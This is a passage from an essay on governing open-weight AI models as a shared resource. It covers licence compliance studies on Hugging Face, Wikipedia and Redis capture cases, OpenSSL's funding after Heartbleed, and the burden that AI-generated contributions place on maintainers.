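Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Permissive licences covered 61.4 percent of them, and the model card or licence mentioned a use policy for only 21.2 percent. Most of those policies were part of a custom licence, such as Llama's. Another 19.2 percent of the 500 were Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which publishes a usage policy on its website but does not mention it in the cards or licences. Someone who downloads a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 is therefore allowed by the licence to do things that the website forbids. US courts have generally been reluctant to enforce terms that people had no real notice of, so the policy probably has little legal force against that person.

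Every licence for model weights, including the GPL, has a more basic problem because it rests on copyright, which may not cover weights. Copyright protects the work of human authors. Programmers write source code, but a training process produces weights, and Chae and colleagues think copyright is less likely to cover them, although there is no settled precedent. If copyright does not cover weights, nobody needs the developer's permission to copy a model, and a claim like the one in *Jacobsen* would fail. The developer would have to rely on contract law. A contract generally binds only people who have agreed to it, such as someone who clicked "accept" on a gated page, and not someone who got the file from a friend.

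### What happens to licences downstream

Restrictions also get lost in practice. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of derivatives and their parents in their collection of 1.86 million models. The licence had changed in 14.98 percent of the 320,065 pairs, or about 48,000. The researchers ordered the 20 most common licences so that as many changes as possible ran from an earlier licence to a later one. If the changes had been random, no order would have fitted many more than half of them, but this one fitted 84 percent. The first eight were Llama, Gemma, OpenRAIL or non-commercial licences, and MIT and Apache 2.0 came later, though a generic OpenRAIL label came sixteenth.

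Eighty-five percent of derivatives kept their parent's licence, and a changed label does not prove a breach. But some changes are hard to defend. The licence for Google's Gemma models required anyone who passed on a derivative to include a copy of the licence, yet Gemma derivatives that changed licence most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the appeal of openness outweighs the fear of being sued.

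The losses seem much larger when a model becomes part of an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub for Python programs that used any of 9,112 popular models. They parsed each program to confirm that it loaded the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment, then scanned the repository for licence texts. They judged that the repository's licence broke the model's terms in 35.5 percent of 362,424 links between models and repositories. Most of these cases involved a model with an AI-specific licence in a repository with a permissive one. Only 0.4 percent of the links from models with AI-specific licences led to repositories that kept a licence of that kind.

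The 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on how one reads the licences. Two compatibility tables designed mainly for ordinary software give 1.1 and 3.2 percent. Jewitt and colleagues argue that these tables omit the duty to pass on use restrictions, which is a fair criticism. But a program that downloads Llama by name when it starts does not contain a copy of Llama, and its author may be entitled to license the program's own code however they like. The result is better evidence that application developers ignore model licences than that a third of them could lose a lawsuit.

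Developers ignore permissive licences too. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, the same research group (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) followed 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application and found that 95.8 percent of models labelled MIT, Apache or BSD did not include the licence text. Where a model did have the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75 percent of the applications using it kept the notice. Copying a text file takes almost no effort and doesn't restrict what anyone can do, so most of these omissions must be carelessness. That is mildly encouraging for use restrictions, because software can remind careless people. In the earlier audit, a prototype tool could suggest a compatible licence for 86.4 percent of the conflicts between models and applications.

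### The governance horizon

Laufer and colleagues compared parent models with their immediate derivatives. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, followed restrictions through many generations. They collected 2,142,823 model repositories from Hugging Face in October 2025 and used tags and model cards to identify 1,033,781 links between models. They classified each licence by whether it restricted use, with a rule-based program that searched for prohibitions close to words for particular harms. On 200 licence texts that a person and a language model had also classified, the program found 91 percent of the restrictive ones and was right about 96 percent of those it marked as restrictive.

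They found that visible evidence of a restriction has a half-life of 1.31 steps. In other words, each new generation loses about 41 percent of what the previous one had:

share remaining after one more step = 2^(−1/1.31) ≈ 0.59

The team also asked whether an outsider could tell from public records which restrictions apply to a given model. For this they started from 1,916 original models with restrictions and looked at 133,812 descendants within ten steps. They counted a descendant as undecidable if it had no recognisable licence, if one of its ancestors had none, or if it merged models with conflicting terms and did not show how to reconcile them. If D(h) is the share of models h steps down that an outsider can still decide, the governance horizon is the first step at which that share falls to a chosen threshold α:

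H(α) = the smallest h for which D(h) ≤ α

With α set at 20 percent, the horizon is seven steps. D falls to 26 percent at the sixth step and 9 percent at the seventh.

The headline figure of seven steps understates how early the problem begins, since only 38 percent of models were decidable after a single step. The decline is uneven, and the share was sometimes above half between the second and fourth steps. But with a threshold of 40 percent instead of 20, the horizon would be one step. Many derivatives are made directly from a famous model, and most of the uncertainty is already present at that first step.

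Xu and colleagues believe the cause is the way models pass from one developer to the next. Fine-tuning carries over a model's abilities automatically, but someone has to re-enter the restrictions each time. For comparison, they followed GPL packages through the software registry PyPI, where packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form. On a scale from 0 for permissive licences to 1 for strong copyleft, the average score fell from 1.00 to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then roughly levelled off. This supports their explanation only loosely, because it measures how strict licences are, not whether anyone can work out which terms apply.

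They also simulated remedies that a hub could adopt. If models without a licence inherited their parents' terms, the horizon did not move until the hub had applied the rule to well over half of them, because many have no ancestor with a clear licence. The horizon moved sooner if the hub required a licence for every model and treated those with nothing to inherit as restricted. Applying this rule to half of the unlabelled models raised the average horizon to 8.5 steps, and applying it to three-quarters raised it to 19.8. A default label like this makes the record clear, but it may also impose restrictions that no developer asked for.

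Xu and colleagues note that a restriction can remain legally binding after the public evidence for it has disappeared, but in practice even a willing company cannot comply with terms it has no way of finding.

### Who a penalty can reach

A bank that wants to build a customer-service tool on Llama will probably have its lawyers read the licence, since a breach could lead to a lawsuit and force the bank to withdraw the tool. A fraudster who uses the same model to write messages that appear to come from the bank already risks prison. The licence adds a small chance of a civil claim from Meta, which would first have to identify the fraudster and the model used, so anyone whom the criminal law does not deter is unlikely to worry about the licence.

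Copyleft breaches are seldom hard to detect, because they involve distributing software, which leaves evidence. Linksys, for example, breached the licence with routers it sold in shops. Someone who runs a model at home to plan a crime distributes nothing, so they leave no such evidence. Ending their licence also doesn't remove the model from their computer, whereas Wikipedia can at least stop a vandal from editing with a blocked account.

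Use restrictions also leave enforcement to a developer with little reason to sue. The victim of a model's misuse is usually not a party to the licence and cannot enforce it. The developer can, but it gave the model away and has lost no sales, and a court case would cost money and draw attention to the misuse. Under the GPL, by contrast, the programmers who can sue a company for breaking the licence are also the people the company has wronged.

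Liability law could give victims a claim of their own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that companies which distribute open-weight models commercially should bear a proportionate share of legal responsibility for foreseeable harms. The proposal follows the European Union's revised rules on defective products, which count software as a product. Commercial distributors can be found and have assets, so the penalty could be enforced against them. It would encourage them to test and label the models they host, but it would not apply to volunteers who share models for free.

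According to McDuff and colleagues, nobody had tested responsible-use clauses in court as of May 2025. A ruling against a well-known company could make other firms take the clauses more seriously, but they might take them less seriously if a judge decided that copyright does not protect weights.

### Tools for tracking compliance

McDuff and colleagues think the lack of enforcement is partly due to a lack of tools. Existing scanners can find programs that include a particular model, but they are much less able to show whether people are using it in ways its licence restricts. The team proposes fingerprints that identify a model even after someone has modified it, watermarks in its output, and public channels for reporting violations.

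Techniques for identifying a model, such as watermarks, would help most against companies that offer a service to the public. An investigator could question a chatbot, recognise the model behind it and check whether the service complies with the licence. Someone who runs a model privately doesn't have to let an investigator question it, and can often switch off a watermark because they control the software that turns the model's calculations into text. Monitoring private machines more closely would sacrifice the privacy that open weights offer.

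### Use clauses as a statement of norms

Supporters of use clauses also see benefits that do not depend on lawsuits. Chae and colleagues argue that a use policy can set shared expectations even where nobody can enforce it. A hub can ask people to acknowledge the policy before they download a model. It can already demote or remove models without relying on a licence, but written terms make it easier to explain a removal to an uploader who objects.

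Some evidence suggests that such norms exist. McDuff and colleagues compared the wording of several widely used licences and found that most shared at least a tenth of their two-word phrases with another licence in the group. Some of this overlap probably comes from copying, but even then, developers in different countries chose to copy similar prohibitions.

Licence restrictions burden the people who obey them. The licence for BLOOM, a multilingual model trained on a public supercomputer, forbids using it to give medical advice. A careful clinic would comply and look for another model, even if BLOOM with a doctor checking its answers would have served patients well, while a seller of fake cures would ignore the ban. Chae and colleagues cite the view that private rules on conduct are justifiable only if they are clear and proportionate and there is wide agreement that the conduct is wrong.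 A ban on child sexual abuse material easily meets these conditions, but a general ban on medical advice probably does not.

No one yet knows whether use policies reduce misuse. Chae and colleagues suggest comparing misuse of models with and without thorough policies, but they expect that the policies' effect will be hard to isolate. Developers who write careful policies may also train their models more carefully, and people planning a crime may choose a model with fewer safeguards.

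## Capture by insiders or sponsors, and the right to fork

An administrator can block a vandal, a maintainer can refuse a patch and a copyright owner can sue, but each could also use that power against honest contributors. Capture occurs when a small group or a sponsor gains control of a commons and uses it for its own ends. The best-known case on Wikipedia is the Croatian edition, which a group of nationalist administrators controlled from about 2011 to 2020.

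### How a small group took over Croatian Wikipedia

Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, and the editors of each one write their own rules and choose their own administrators. The Wikimedia Foundation rarely intervenes in local decisions. Bureaucrats are editors who can appoint administrators. Checkusers can see which internet addresses an account has used and so expose sockpuppets, the extra accounts one person uses to pose as several people.

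*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reconstructs the takeover from 15 interviews, mostly with editors and administrators of the Croatian and Serbian editions. Most of Croatian Wikipedia's founders drifted away between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. One editor said this group's leader wanted to "rule Wikipedia". For a time this person was practically the only active bureaucrat, so anyone who wanted a post had to be on good terms with the leader's circle.

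A second administrator built a personal following and moved discussions to private channels on Discord and Telegram. He installed friendly administrators and two allied checkusers, whose job was to catch sockpuppets. One of the checkusers later fabricated technical data to try to clear him of wrongdoing. The group used sockpuppets to rig administrator elections and, according to a summary that The Signpost (2024) quotes, to make its policies appear to have grassroots support.

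The group then distorted articles about history. Jasenovac was a concentration camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state during the Second World War and massacred hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and dissidents. Between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp". It gave historians' estimates of the number of victims no more weight than deniers' much lower figures. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* lists another claim, that Hitler attacked Poland because Poles had committed genocide against Germans.

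Administrators used the tools that protect other editions from vandals against editors who objected. They watched the recent-changes log for edits on LGBT topics and repeatedly deleted them over points of language or style. One administrator blocked an editor for pointing out the edition's far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. The edition had no written policy on when administrators could block people. Many editors left, which made the group's majority more secure.

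### Ten years to remove them

Editors were complaining by about 2007, and in 2013 the Croatian education minister advised pupils not to use Croatian Wikipedia. Editors from other Wikipedias joined several public discussions about it on Meta, the Wikimedia movement's coordination site, but for years these changed little. In November 2020, after one such discussion, Kubura, a leading administrator who had used about 80 sockpuppet accounts, was banned from all Wikimedia projects. Others in the group lost their positions, and editors who had left began to return.

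Volunteers decided on the ban, although The Record credits the Wikimedia Foundation with it. The Foundation hired an outside expert, who began work in February 2021, and published his assessment that June. According to *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), the expert confirmed that ideologically driven users had dominated the edition and warned that they might try again under new names. He recommended that the Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions choose administrators together and consider merging, since their languages are mutually intelligible. He also saw the failure of the earlier discussions on Meta as a sign of "significant weakness" in how the movement governs itself. Jan Eissfeldt, who led the Foundation's trust and safety work, conceded that the Foundation had not adequately understood some of the risks.

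Ostrom's principle of nested governance worked here, in that a wider community could overrule a captured local one. But the encyclopedia misled its readers for a decade. The Foundation has since acted more directly elsewhere. In December 2022 it banned 16 users in the Middle East and North Africa, including seven administrators of Arabic Wikipedia, over conflicts of interest.

### Why the Serbian edition escaped

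The expert blamed the takeover partly on the 2003 decision to set up separate national editions, because editors then sorted themselves by political outlook and faced fewer opponents. Kharazian and colleagues reply that Serbian and Bosnian Wikipedia came out of the same split, but nobody took over their governance. They attribute the difference to a combination of three features of Croatian Wikipedia. It was a valuable target, with a large audience that cared about national history. It also let few newcomers into positions of power in its early years, and it relied more on personal relationships than on written rules.

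Serbian Wikipedia was just as valuable a target but differed on the other two. One of its founders made anyone who stayed and edited for a month an administrator, and made them a bureaucrat after two months. This spread power among people who disagreed with one another. One editor put the balance between liberals and right-wingers at about "50-50". The edition also had a procedure for removing administrators, and only accounts at least three months old with enough recent edits could vote, which kept new sockpuppets from voting. Croatian Wikipedia's page about administrators still had no removal procedure in June 2021. Serbian Wikipedia also received outside attention through a local non-profit organisation, Wikimedia Serbia.

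This explanation is plausible, but it rests mainly on two editions and on interviews held after everyone knew the outcome. Some of the differences may also be results of the takeover rather than causes of it, because a group that controls an edition has no reason to write rules for its own removal. Serbian Wikipedia also had more people to defend it, averaging 318 active editors a month since 2016, compared with 181 on the Croatian edition. Avoiding capture does not guarantee neutrality, as the assessment pointed to possible far-right editing on Serbian Wikipedia too.

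### Do wikis tend towards oligarchy?

The sociologist Robert Michels argued in the early twentieth century that large membership organisations end up in the hands of a few leaders, whose interests diverge from those of the members. He called this the iron law of oligarchy. Shaw and Hill tested it in *Laboratories of Oligarchy* (2014), using wikis hosted by the company Wikia. They ranked 76,473 wikis by number of contributors, took the top 1 percent and discarded those with faulty data, which left 683. The median wiki in this sample had 218 registered contributors and seven administrators.

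They followed these wikis week by week from 2004 to April 2010. A wiki appointed a new administrator in only 2 percent of the weeks, and the odds fell as its number of registered contributors grew:

odds of appointing an administrator ∝ (registered contributors)^(−0.21)

Having ten times as many contributors multiplies the odds by about 0.62, which would lower a 2 percent chance in a given week to about 1.2 percent. The estimate holds constant the wiki's age, its number of pages and administrators, and that week's activity, so it doesn't mean that every busy, growing wiki appoints fewer people.

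Shaw and Hill also found that administrators of larger wikis did more of the editing on policy pages and more often reverted experienced contributors (those with at least five accepted edits and no more than a quarter of their edits reverted). Both effects were small, amounting to fractions of an edit per week on a typical wiki, and administrators can have good reasons to revert experienced contributors. The study is therefore good evidence that early leaders tend to stay in charge, but weaker evidence that they pursue their own interests at the members' expense.

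Shaw and Hill add that some wikis looked more democratic than others. In a study of how Wikipedia makes decisions, the sociologist Piotr Konieczny found many factors that prevent or slow oligarchy. His finding is compatible with theirs because Wikipedia is much larger than nearly all of the wikis they studied and has more elaborate rules. The Croatian case suggests that such rules need to be in place before a determined group arrives.

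### When the sponsor changes the terms

A company that employs a project's main developers and owns its name can capture the project without rigging any elections. Redis is a database that keeps its data in memory so that websites can read it quickly. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo started it in 2009 under the permissive BSD licence. Redis Labs, which sold Redis as a hosted service, hired him in 2015 and later renamed itself Redis. When he stepped back in 2020, a small core team that included engineers from Amazon and Alibaba took over.

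In 2018 the company said that Redis would stay under the BSD licence. On 20 March 2024 it announced that new versions would be offered under a choice of two stricter licences. One forbids selling Redis as a competing hosted service. The other requires anyone who offers Redis as a service to publish the source code of everything they use to run that service. The company complained that cloud providers earned a great deal from Redis and paid little towards its development. It didn't need outside contributors' permission for the change, because the BSD licence lets anyone include their code in a product with stricter terms.

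Eight days later, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, announced a fork called Valkey, a separately governed project that started from a copy of Redis 7.2.4, which was still under the BSD licence. Amazon, Google, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap supported it. Several experienced Redis contributors joined Valkey, including Madelyn Olson of Amazon, who had been on the Redis core team. The first Valkey release came out in April and a major new version in September. Fedora replaced Redis with Valkey in its next version, and Amazon charged less for hosted Valkey than for hosted Redis.

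In May 2025 Redis added the AGPL, an open-source copyleft licence, as a third licensing option. Its chief executive, Rowan Trollope, said the earlier licence change had achieved its aim, since Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but had hurt the company's relationship with its community. The fork restored a freely licensed version within weeks of that change, and probably helped bring Redis itself back to an open-source licence a year later.

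### What a fork needs

Valkey's founders had a complete copy of the code and a licence that allowed them to continue developing it. They also had contributors who already understood the code, and employers willing to pay them. Without those contributors and employers, Valkey would have been a copy of Redis 7.2.4 that slowly became outdated. The employers were some of the world's richest companies, and volunteers alone might have struggled to keep up. Control passed from one company to a committee of engineers from several, which is an improvement but still leaves most of the power with corporate employees.

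A fork also has to attract users. The licence on Wikipedia's text allowed opponents of the Croatian administrators to copy every article and start again, and they could also move to the older Serbo-Croatian edition. But one Croatian editor told Kharazian and colleagues that this edition was "invisible" to most internet users in Croatia, because search engines favour the national editions. It averaged only 40 active editors a month. Valkey also had to give up a well-known name, Redis, but Amazon and Google could offer it to their existing customers.

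Copyleft makes this kind of capture harder. Linux is under the GPL, and thousands of people own the copyright in parts of it, so no company can put future versions under restrictive terms without permission from all of them. Some copyleft projects lose this protection because they ask contributors to give a sponsor the right to relicense their work.

### Who decides what goes into a model

Most open-weight models have no elected administrators or independent maintainers, so there is no community position for an outsider to capture. Because the developer alone decides what to train and release, users lose no control when it changes direction.

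Linåker, Ding and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* and found five ways of organising a project. It may be run by a single company, as Llama is by Meta, by a single research institute, or by several research organisations together. The other two types are grassroots projects, sponsored either by a non-profit or by a company. The five types differ in how far they centralise control and how they involve outsiders.

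The sample is weighted towards collaborative projects. The researchers started with 250 of the most downloaded language models on Hugging Face, noticed that none came from community-driven projects, and added several such projects that they already knew about. The 14 projects therefore show what forms of governance exist, but not how common they are. Since the original list included no models from community-driven projects, it suggests that few popular models come from them.

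Secrecy is one reason outsiders play such a small part. A developer at the Allen Institute for AI, which makes the fully open model OLMo, told the researchers that companies treat their training methods as "a very closely guarded secret". The need to plan ahead is another reason. The developer said the team had to settle any collaboration before work began, because it would change which experiments they ran. A Linux maintainer can consider a patch from a stranger at almost any time, but a team halfway through an expensive training run can't easily do the same.

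BigScience, the collaboration that built BLOOM, is the best-known exception. More than 1,000 people from 250 organisations and 66 countries took part. Hugging Face coordinated the work, and the French government subsidised time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. BigCode also welcomed outside researchers, but one person from ServiceNow and one from Hugging Face led its steering committee, and those two companies supplied the processors. In both projects, volunteers had a say in the model, but a few sponsors controlled the supply of computing power needed to train it.

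BigScience was also a temporary research workshop, so it left no permanent body responsible for training a successor. A newer project, Marin, tries to work more like an open-source software project. It conducts its research in public from the start, with proposed changes and community review on GitHub. If such projects succeed, they will have positions of trust worth capturing, as Jia Tan captured a maintainer's role in xz. Serbian Wikipedia's rules for removing administrators and screening voters would then be more relevant to AI than they are now.

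### Copying the weights, not the means to train

If a company releases three generations of a model under the Apache licence and then keeps the fourth for paying customers, the model's users are in some ways as well placed as Valkey's founders were. They have a complete copy of the third model and a permissive licence, and many know how to fine-tune. They can correct some of its faults, adapt it to new tasks and publish the results under a new name.

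People who fork an open-weight model usually lack the means to train a competitive successor. A programmer can change a few lines of Redis and recompile it on a laptop, and the rest of the program keeps working. Fine-tuning can teach an old model new skills, but a large general improvement usually takes far more training, often from scratch. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the 2.1 million processor hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost $4.2 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments.

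Many users don't have the original training data either. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed training data made up 79.3 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in 2022 but only 39 percent in 2025. A group that forks a model without its data cannot repeat the original training with improvements, however much money it raises.

Six of the 14 projects that Linåker and colleagues studied depend in this way on models from other developers. One is run by AI Singapore, a public research institute. It trained the first version of its SEA-LION model itself, then based versions 2 to 4 on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. This may have been a sensible use of public money, since a strong foreign model gives a small team a better start than it could afford alone. But Meta's and Google's decisions now affect what AI Singapore can offer next.

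### How concentrated the ecosystem is

Dependence on other developers is less worrying if there are many to choose from. Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, measured this with the site's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They studied 851,000 models with 2.2 billion downloads, counting at most one download per user per day. They based much of the analysis on downloads within a year of a model's creation, to exclude old models that software fetches automatically.

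One of their measures is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to judge how far a few firms dominate a market. It adds up the squares of the market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If ten developers have 10 percent each, the index is 0.10. If one has 70 percent and three others have 10 percent each, it is 0.52. Squaring the shares gives more weight to the largest ones, so the index rises sharply when one developer's share grows much larger than the others'.

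Downloads were most concentrated before late 2022, when Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60 percent of them. Concentration fell sharply after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which many independent developers adapted. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from about 20 percent to more than half. The trend appears even when the researchers credit each download of a derivative to the developer of the original, so the repackaging of famous models doesn't fully explain it.

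Longpre and colleagues think two Chinese developers may be starting to consolidate the market. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek had 9.6 percent of downloads and Alibaba's Qwen had 4.6 percent. Their combined share was still far below that of the three American companies a few years earlier.

lmstudio-community was the most downloaded publisher that year, with 16.4 percent of downloads. It mainly converts other developers' models into formats that run on personal computers. Its users rely on it as well as on the original developers, so its account would be a valuable target for the kind of theft that hit npm.

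Download figures are a limited measure of power. They leave out closed models and other hubs, such as ModelScope, and they count a small model that a student tries once as much as one that a bank builds its business on. They also don't show how many of these developers could train a leading model from scratch. Thousands of people can publish popular adapters for an image generator, but they would all be affected if the few companies that train the underlying models stopped releasing them.

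### Foundations, public models and competition

A foundation can hold a project's name and write rules that stop any single company from taking over. The Linux Foundation did this for Valkey, and its AI branch hosts RWKV, an open language model. This would help if a model's sponsor tried to change its licence or push out other contributors. But it doesn't solve the problem of computing power unless the foundation's members also pay for training. A foundation can also be slow to act on abuse by people who nominally follow its principles, as in the Croatian case.

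Tan and colleagues argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that open-source AI needs public AI to complement it. By public AI they mean infrastructure and institutions that keep models accessible and govern them in the public interest. They reason that a model, unlike most software, still needs costly computing power, further training and oversight after its release, and that only a few organisations can provide these. Public supercomputers have already been used to train large models, including BLOOM and Apertus. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, together with its training code and detailed information on its data.

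Public funding addresses the main weakness of a fork because it pays for the next model as well as the upkeep of the last one. But it also makes the government a sponsor, which could cut the budget or press a public laboratory to make its model repeat an official version of history, as the Croatian administrators did with their encyclopedia. Funding from several countries, published training data, and written rules for appointing and removing the people in charge would make this harder. Public models also have to be good enough for people to choose them. In Tan and colleagues' own figures, the most open models had far fewer downloads than Llama.

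Competition between developers already provides some protection. Typhoon, a Thai language model from a bank's innovation arm, has used Mistral, Llama, Qwen and Gemma models as the base for different versions. If the developer of one of these models imposed unacceptable terms, the team could probably switch to another, although it would have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing. But several developers could change course together because they face the same costs or the same government. A public model would be most valuable then, even if it was somewhat weaker than the best private ones, because projects such as Typhoon could still build on it.

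### Open weights as a check on power

Some supporters of open weights see the weights themselves as a remedy for concentrated power. A company that controls a closed model can raise its price, change its behaviour or cut off a customer, but a developer can't do any of this to people who run their own copy of an open model. Developers can't recall released weights, which makes a dangerous release hard to correct but also protects users from losing access. WizardLM-2 stayed available after Microsoft deleted it, and users of any other model with a permissive licence can expect the same if its developer goes bankrupt or comes under political pressure.

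Linåker and colleagues cite a leaked memo in which Google developers warned that the company had "no moat" against open source. They also advised it to "own the ecosystem" by letting open source work for it. Mark Zuckerberg gave a similar reason for releasing Llama when he said that Meta's models would improve as more people used them. A release can therefore weaken one company's position and strengthen another's, and the company releasing the model usually expects to gain from it.

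The right to fork is a real but limited check on capture. Open weights protect people from losing what they already have and let many more people adapt a model to their own needs. They do much less to spread control over what developers build next, which depends on processors, data and skilled staff. The protection also weakens as an old model falls behind, and it is less useful to people who can't afford to run a large model and must rent it from a hosting company. For them, access to several independent hosts matters almost as much as the weights.

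## The labour and money that upkeep needs

Forking a project copies its files without bringing along the people who look after them. Every defence of a commons takes somebody's time. Volunteers check recent Wikipedia edits, maintainers review patches, programmers fix security flaws at short notice, and somebody has to write to companies that ignore a licence.

### OpenSSL before Heartbleed

OpenSSL, the encryption library that contained the Heartbleed flaw, had two main developers in early 2014, although it was the default encryption library on Android and more than a billion Android devices shipped that year. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, describes a project that had almost come to a halt, with nearly 1,500 reported problems unanswered. The developers had no policy for handling security flaws and no release plan, and they were still supporting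 a version from 2005.

In a post reproduced by Zeus News, Steve Marquess, who looked after OpenSSL's finances, wrote that the project's foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations. That would have paid for eight hours of work at the $250 an hour it charged for consulting. The developers earned most of their money from contracts to add particular features or get the software certified, which seldom covered routine work such as reviewing code. Even this income was limited by a lack of people, as nobody was free to carry out signed contracts worth about $100,000.

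A German graduate student wrote the faulty code as a volunteer, and a British consultant reviewed and approved it, as Schneier recounts in *The Human Side of Heartbleed*. Thousands of large companies then used it for free without checking it. Marquess was not surprised that a few overworked volunteers had missed the flaw, and wrote that "the mystery is why it hasn't happened more often".

Each bank and phone maker that adopted OpenSSL increased the damage a flaw could do without adding anyone to look for flaws, although heavy use did not wear out the software itself.

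### What the money bought

In the week after Heartbleed became public, OpenSSL received about 200 donations totalling roughly $9,000, most of them $5 or $10. ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed* reports that Marquess asked for at least six full-time developers instead of one. He thought the companies and governments that relied on OpenSSL should pay for them.

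On 29 May the Linux Foundation (2014) announced the first grants from its new Core Infrastructure Initiative, whose 17 named backers included Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The initiative would pay two developers to work full-time on OpenSSL and a separate group to audit the code. Other donations paid for two more OpenSSL developers. The initiative raised about $5.5 million in commitments over three years, according to Silicon UK's *Linux Foundation's CII Continues To Fund Open-Source Security Efforts*. That is roughly $1.8 million a year for all the projects it supported.

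The money took time to have an effect. The team spent about ten months recruiting, writing policies and planning before it began the main clean-up of the code in February 2015. From July 2014, a core member had to approve every change. Contributors made about 195 changes a month in the years after Heartbleed, up from 60 before it.

People also found far more security flaws, reporting about 30 a year between 2014 and 2016 (91 in total), up from an average of four. Only five of the 91 were in code written after Heartbleed. The rate then fell to about seven a year, and the flaws were less severe. OpenSSL's record had looked best when hardly anyone was checking the code, and Walden concludes that the number of known flaws is a poor measure of security.

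OpenSSL is only one project, and Heartbleed brought it attention as well as money, so outside researchers might have searched the code even without the money. But somebody had to read their reports and write the fixes, and two part-time developers could hardly have dealt with 30 flaws a year on top of the existing backlog.

The initiative's founders wanted to find neglected projects before a crisis, but finding them has proved harder than paying for famous ones. In 2022, eight years after Heartbleed, xz still depended on one unpaid maintainer.

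### Small teams that last

OpenSSL's tiny team was not unusual. In *Internet Success* (2012), Charles Schweik and Robert English asked why some open-source projects last while many others are abandoned. They collected data on 174,333 projects from the hosting site SourceForge and surveyed 1,403 developers. Successful projects generally started small and grew only slightly. A leader would put in many hours, set clear goals and produce something useful early. This attracted users, and a few of them became developers. Garrido-Merchán treats the study as the empirical counterpart of Benkler's theory.

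These are correlations, but they suggest that a project gains more from a second or third committed developer than from a crowd. After Heartbleed, 554 people contributed code to OpenSSL, but 331 of them made only one change. A core member still had to check each of those changes.

### Contributions that cost more to check than to write

In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, Williams (2026) warns that "slop spam" from AI could undermine the communities that sustain shared knowledge. A language model can write a patch or bug report in seconds, but a maintainer may need as long as ever to check it.

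The file-transfer program curl, which runs on billions of devices, has offered a clear example. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, reported that over 15 percent of the security reports it received in earlier years described real flaws, but fewer than 5 percent did in 2025. Each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour. With three people spending half an hour each, the cost works out as:

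reading time per real flaw = 1.5 hours ÷ share of reports that are real

That time therefore rose from about 10 hours to 30. AI was only one cause, since Stenberg estimated that obvious AI slop made up about a fifth of reports in the first half of 2025. In January 2026, he ended curl's cash rewards for finding flaws, hoping to remove the incentive for careless reports.

In the same month, the maintainers of tldraw, a drawing tool with public source code, began automatically closing code changes from outsiders because so many were careless and AI-written. The policy protects their time, but it also turns away the occasional user who might have become the second or third committed developer.

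People have also used AI to find flaws that maintainers were glad to fix. In September 2025 a researcher using AI-assisted scanners sent Stenberg a long list of possible faults in curl, which led to about 50 fixes. The security company AISLE used its AI system to find all 12 of the security flaws for which OpenSSL published fixes in January 2026, and suggested some of the fixes. These reporters checked their findings before sending them, so they did much of the work that careless reporters leave to maintainers.

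English Wikipedia's editors have tightened their rules on generated text. In August 2025 they let administrators delete pages that a language model had obviously written and nobody had checked, without the usual week of discussion. In November they adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. In March 2026 they banned using them to generate or rewrite article text, with exceptions for tidying one's own prose and for translation. Song and colleagues note that volunteers also run an organised clean-up project.

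Korean Wikipedia's editors chose to use a language model and manage the consequences. One of them estimated that their edition had about a tenth as many articles as the English one but only 2.5 percent as many active contributors, so they welcomed help with translation. In the first ten months, 55 people used the community's WikiVault tool, creating 11.1 percent of new articles and adding 27 percent of new text. Nearly 80 percent of them had made more than 1,000 edits before they first used it, so most had the experience to judge its output.

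Reviewing did not speed up to match. According to Song and colleagues, the average WikiVault edit added about 23,000 bytes of text, nearly 60 times the average for other edits. Some users published translations immediately and planned to check them later. One editor counted 3,366 articles in the category for unreviewed translations. Volunteers formed a team to work through the WikiVault articles, and in February 2026 the community limited how many times a day each person could use the tool.

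Articles made with WikiVault were about 14 percentage points more likely than similar new articles to have some text removed in their first week. The difference shrank to 2 points a week later. Editors were evidently correcting some of the output soon after publishing it, but the study measured editing activity, not the accuracy of the remaining text. The tool seems to have been worth having for a community short of writers, as long as it could limit its output to what reviewers could handle.

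### Who looks after the models

Upkeep for open-weight models includes testing derivatives, writing model cards, tracing ancestry, running shared benchmarks and recording incidents. Much of this work falls to the people who upload models. Ajibode and colleagues counted 505,277 active language models from 90,351 contributors on Hugging Face in December 2025. The uploaders they surveyed blamed incomplete documentation partly on time pressure and technical complexity. Users filled the gaps by running their own tests, comparing several sites and looking for signs that others trusted the model. Many users probably repeat the same checks without sharing the results.

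Popularity does not bring models better documentation, just as it did not bring OpenSSL more maintainers. Of the 500 most downloaded models that Chae and colleagues examined, 498 had a model card and 376 had fields about safety. But the number of safety-related terms in a card was almost unrelated to the model's downloads. Cards often warned that a model might produce harmful content without explaining how the model had been tested or when its safeguards failed. Developers also rarely disclosed that they had trained a model on another model's output, so users could not tell where some of its behaviour came from.

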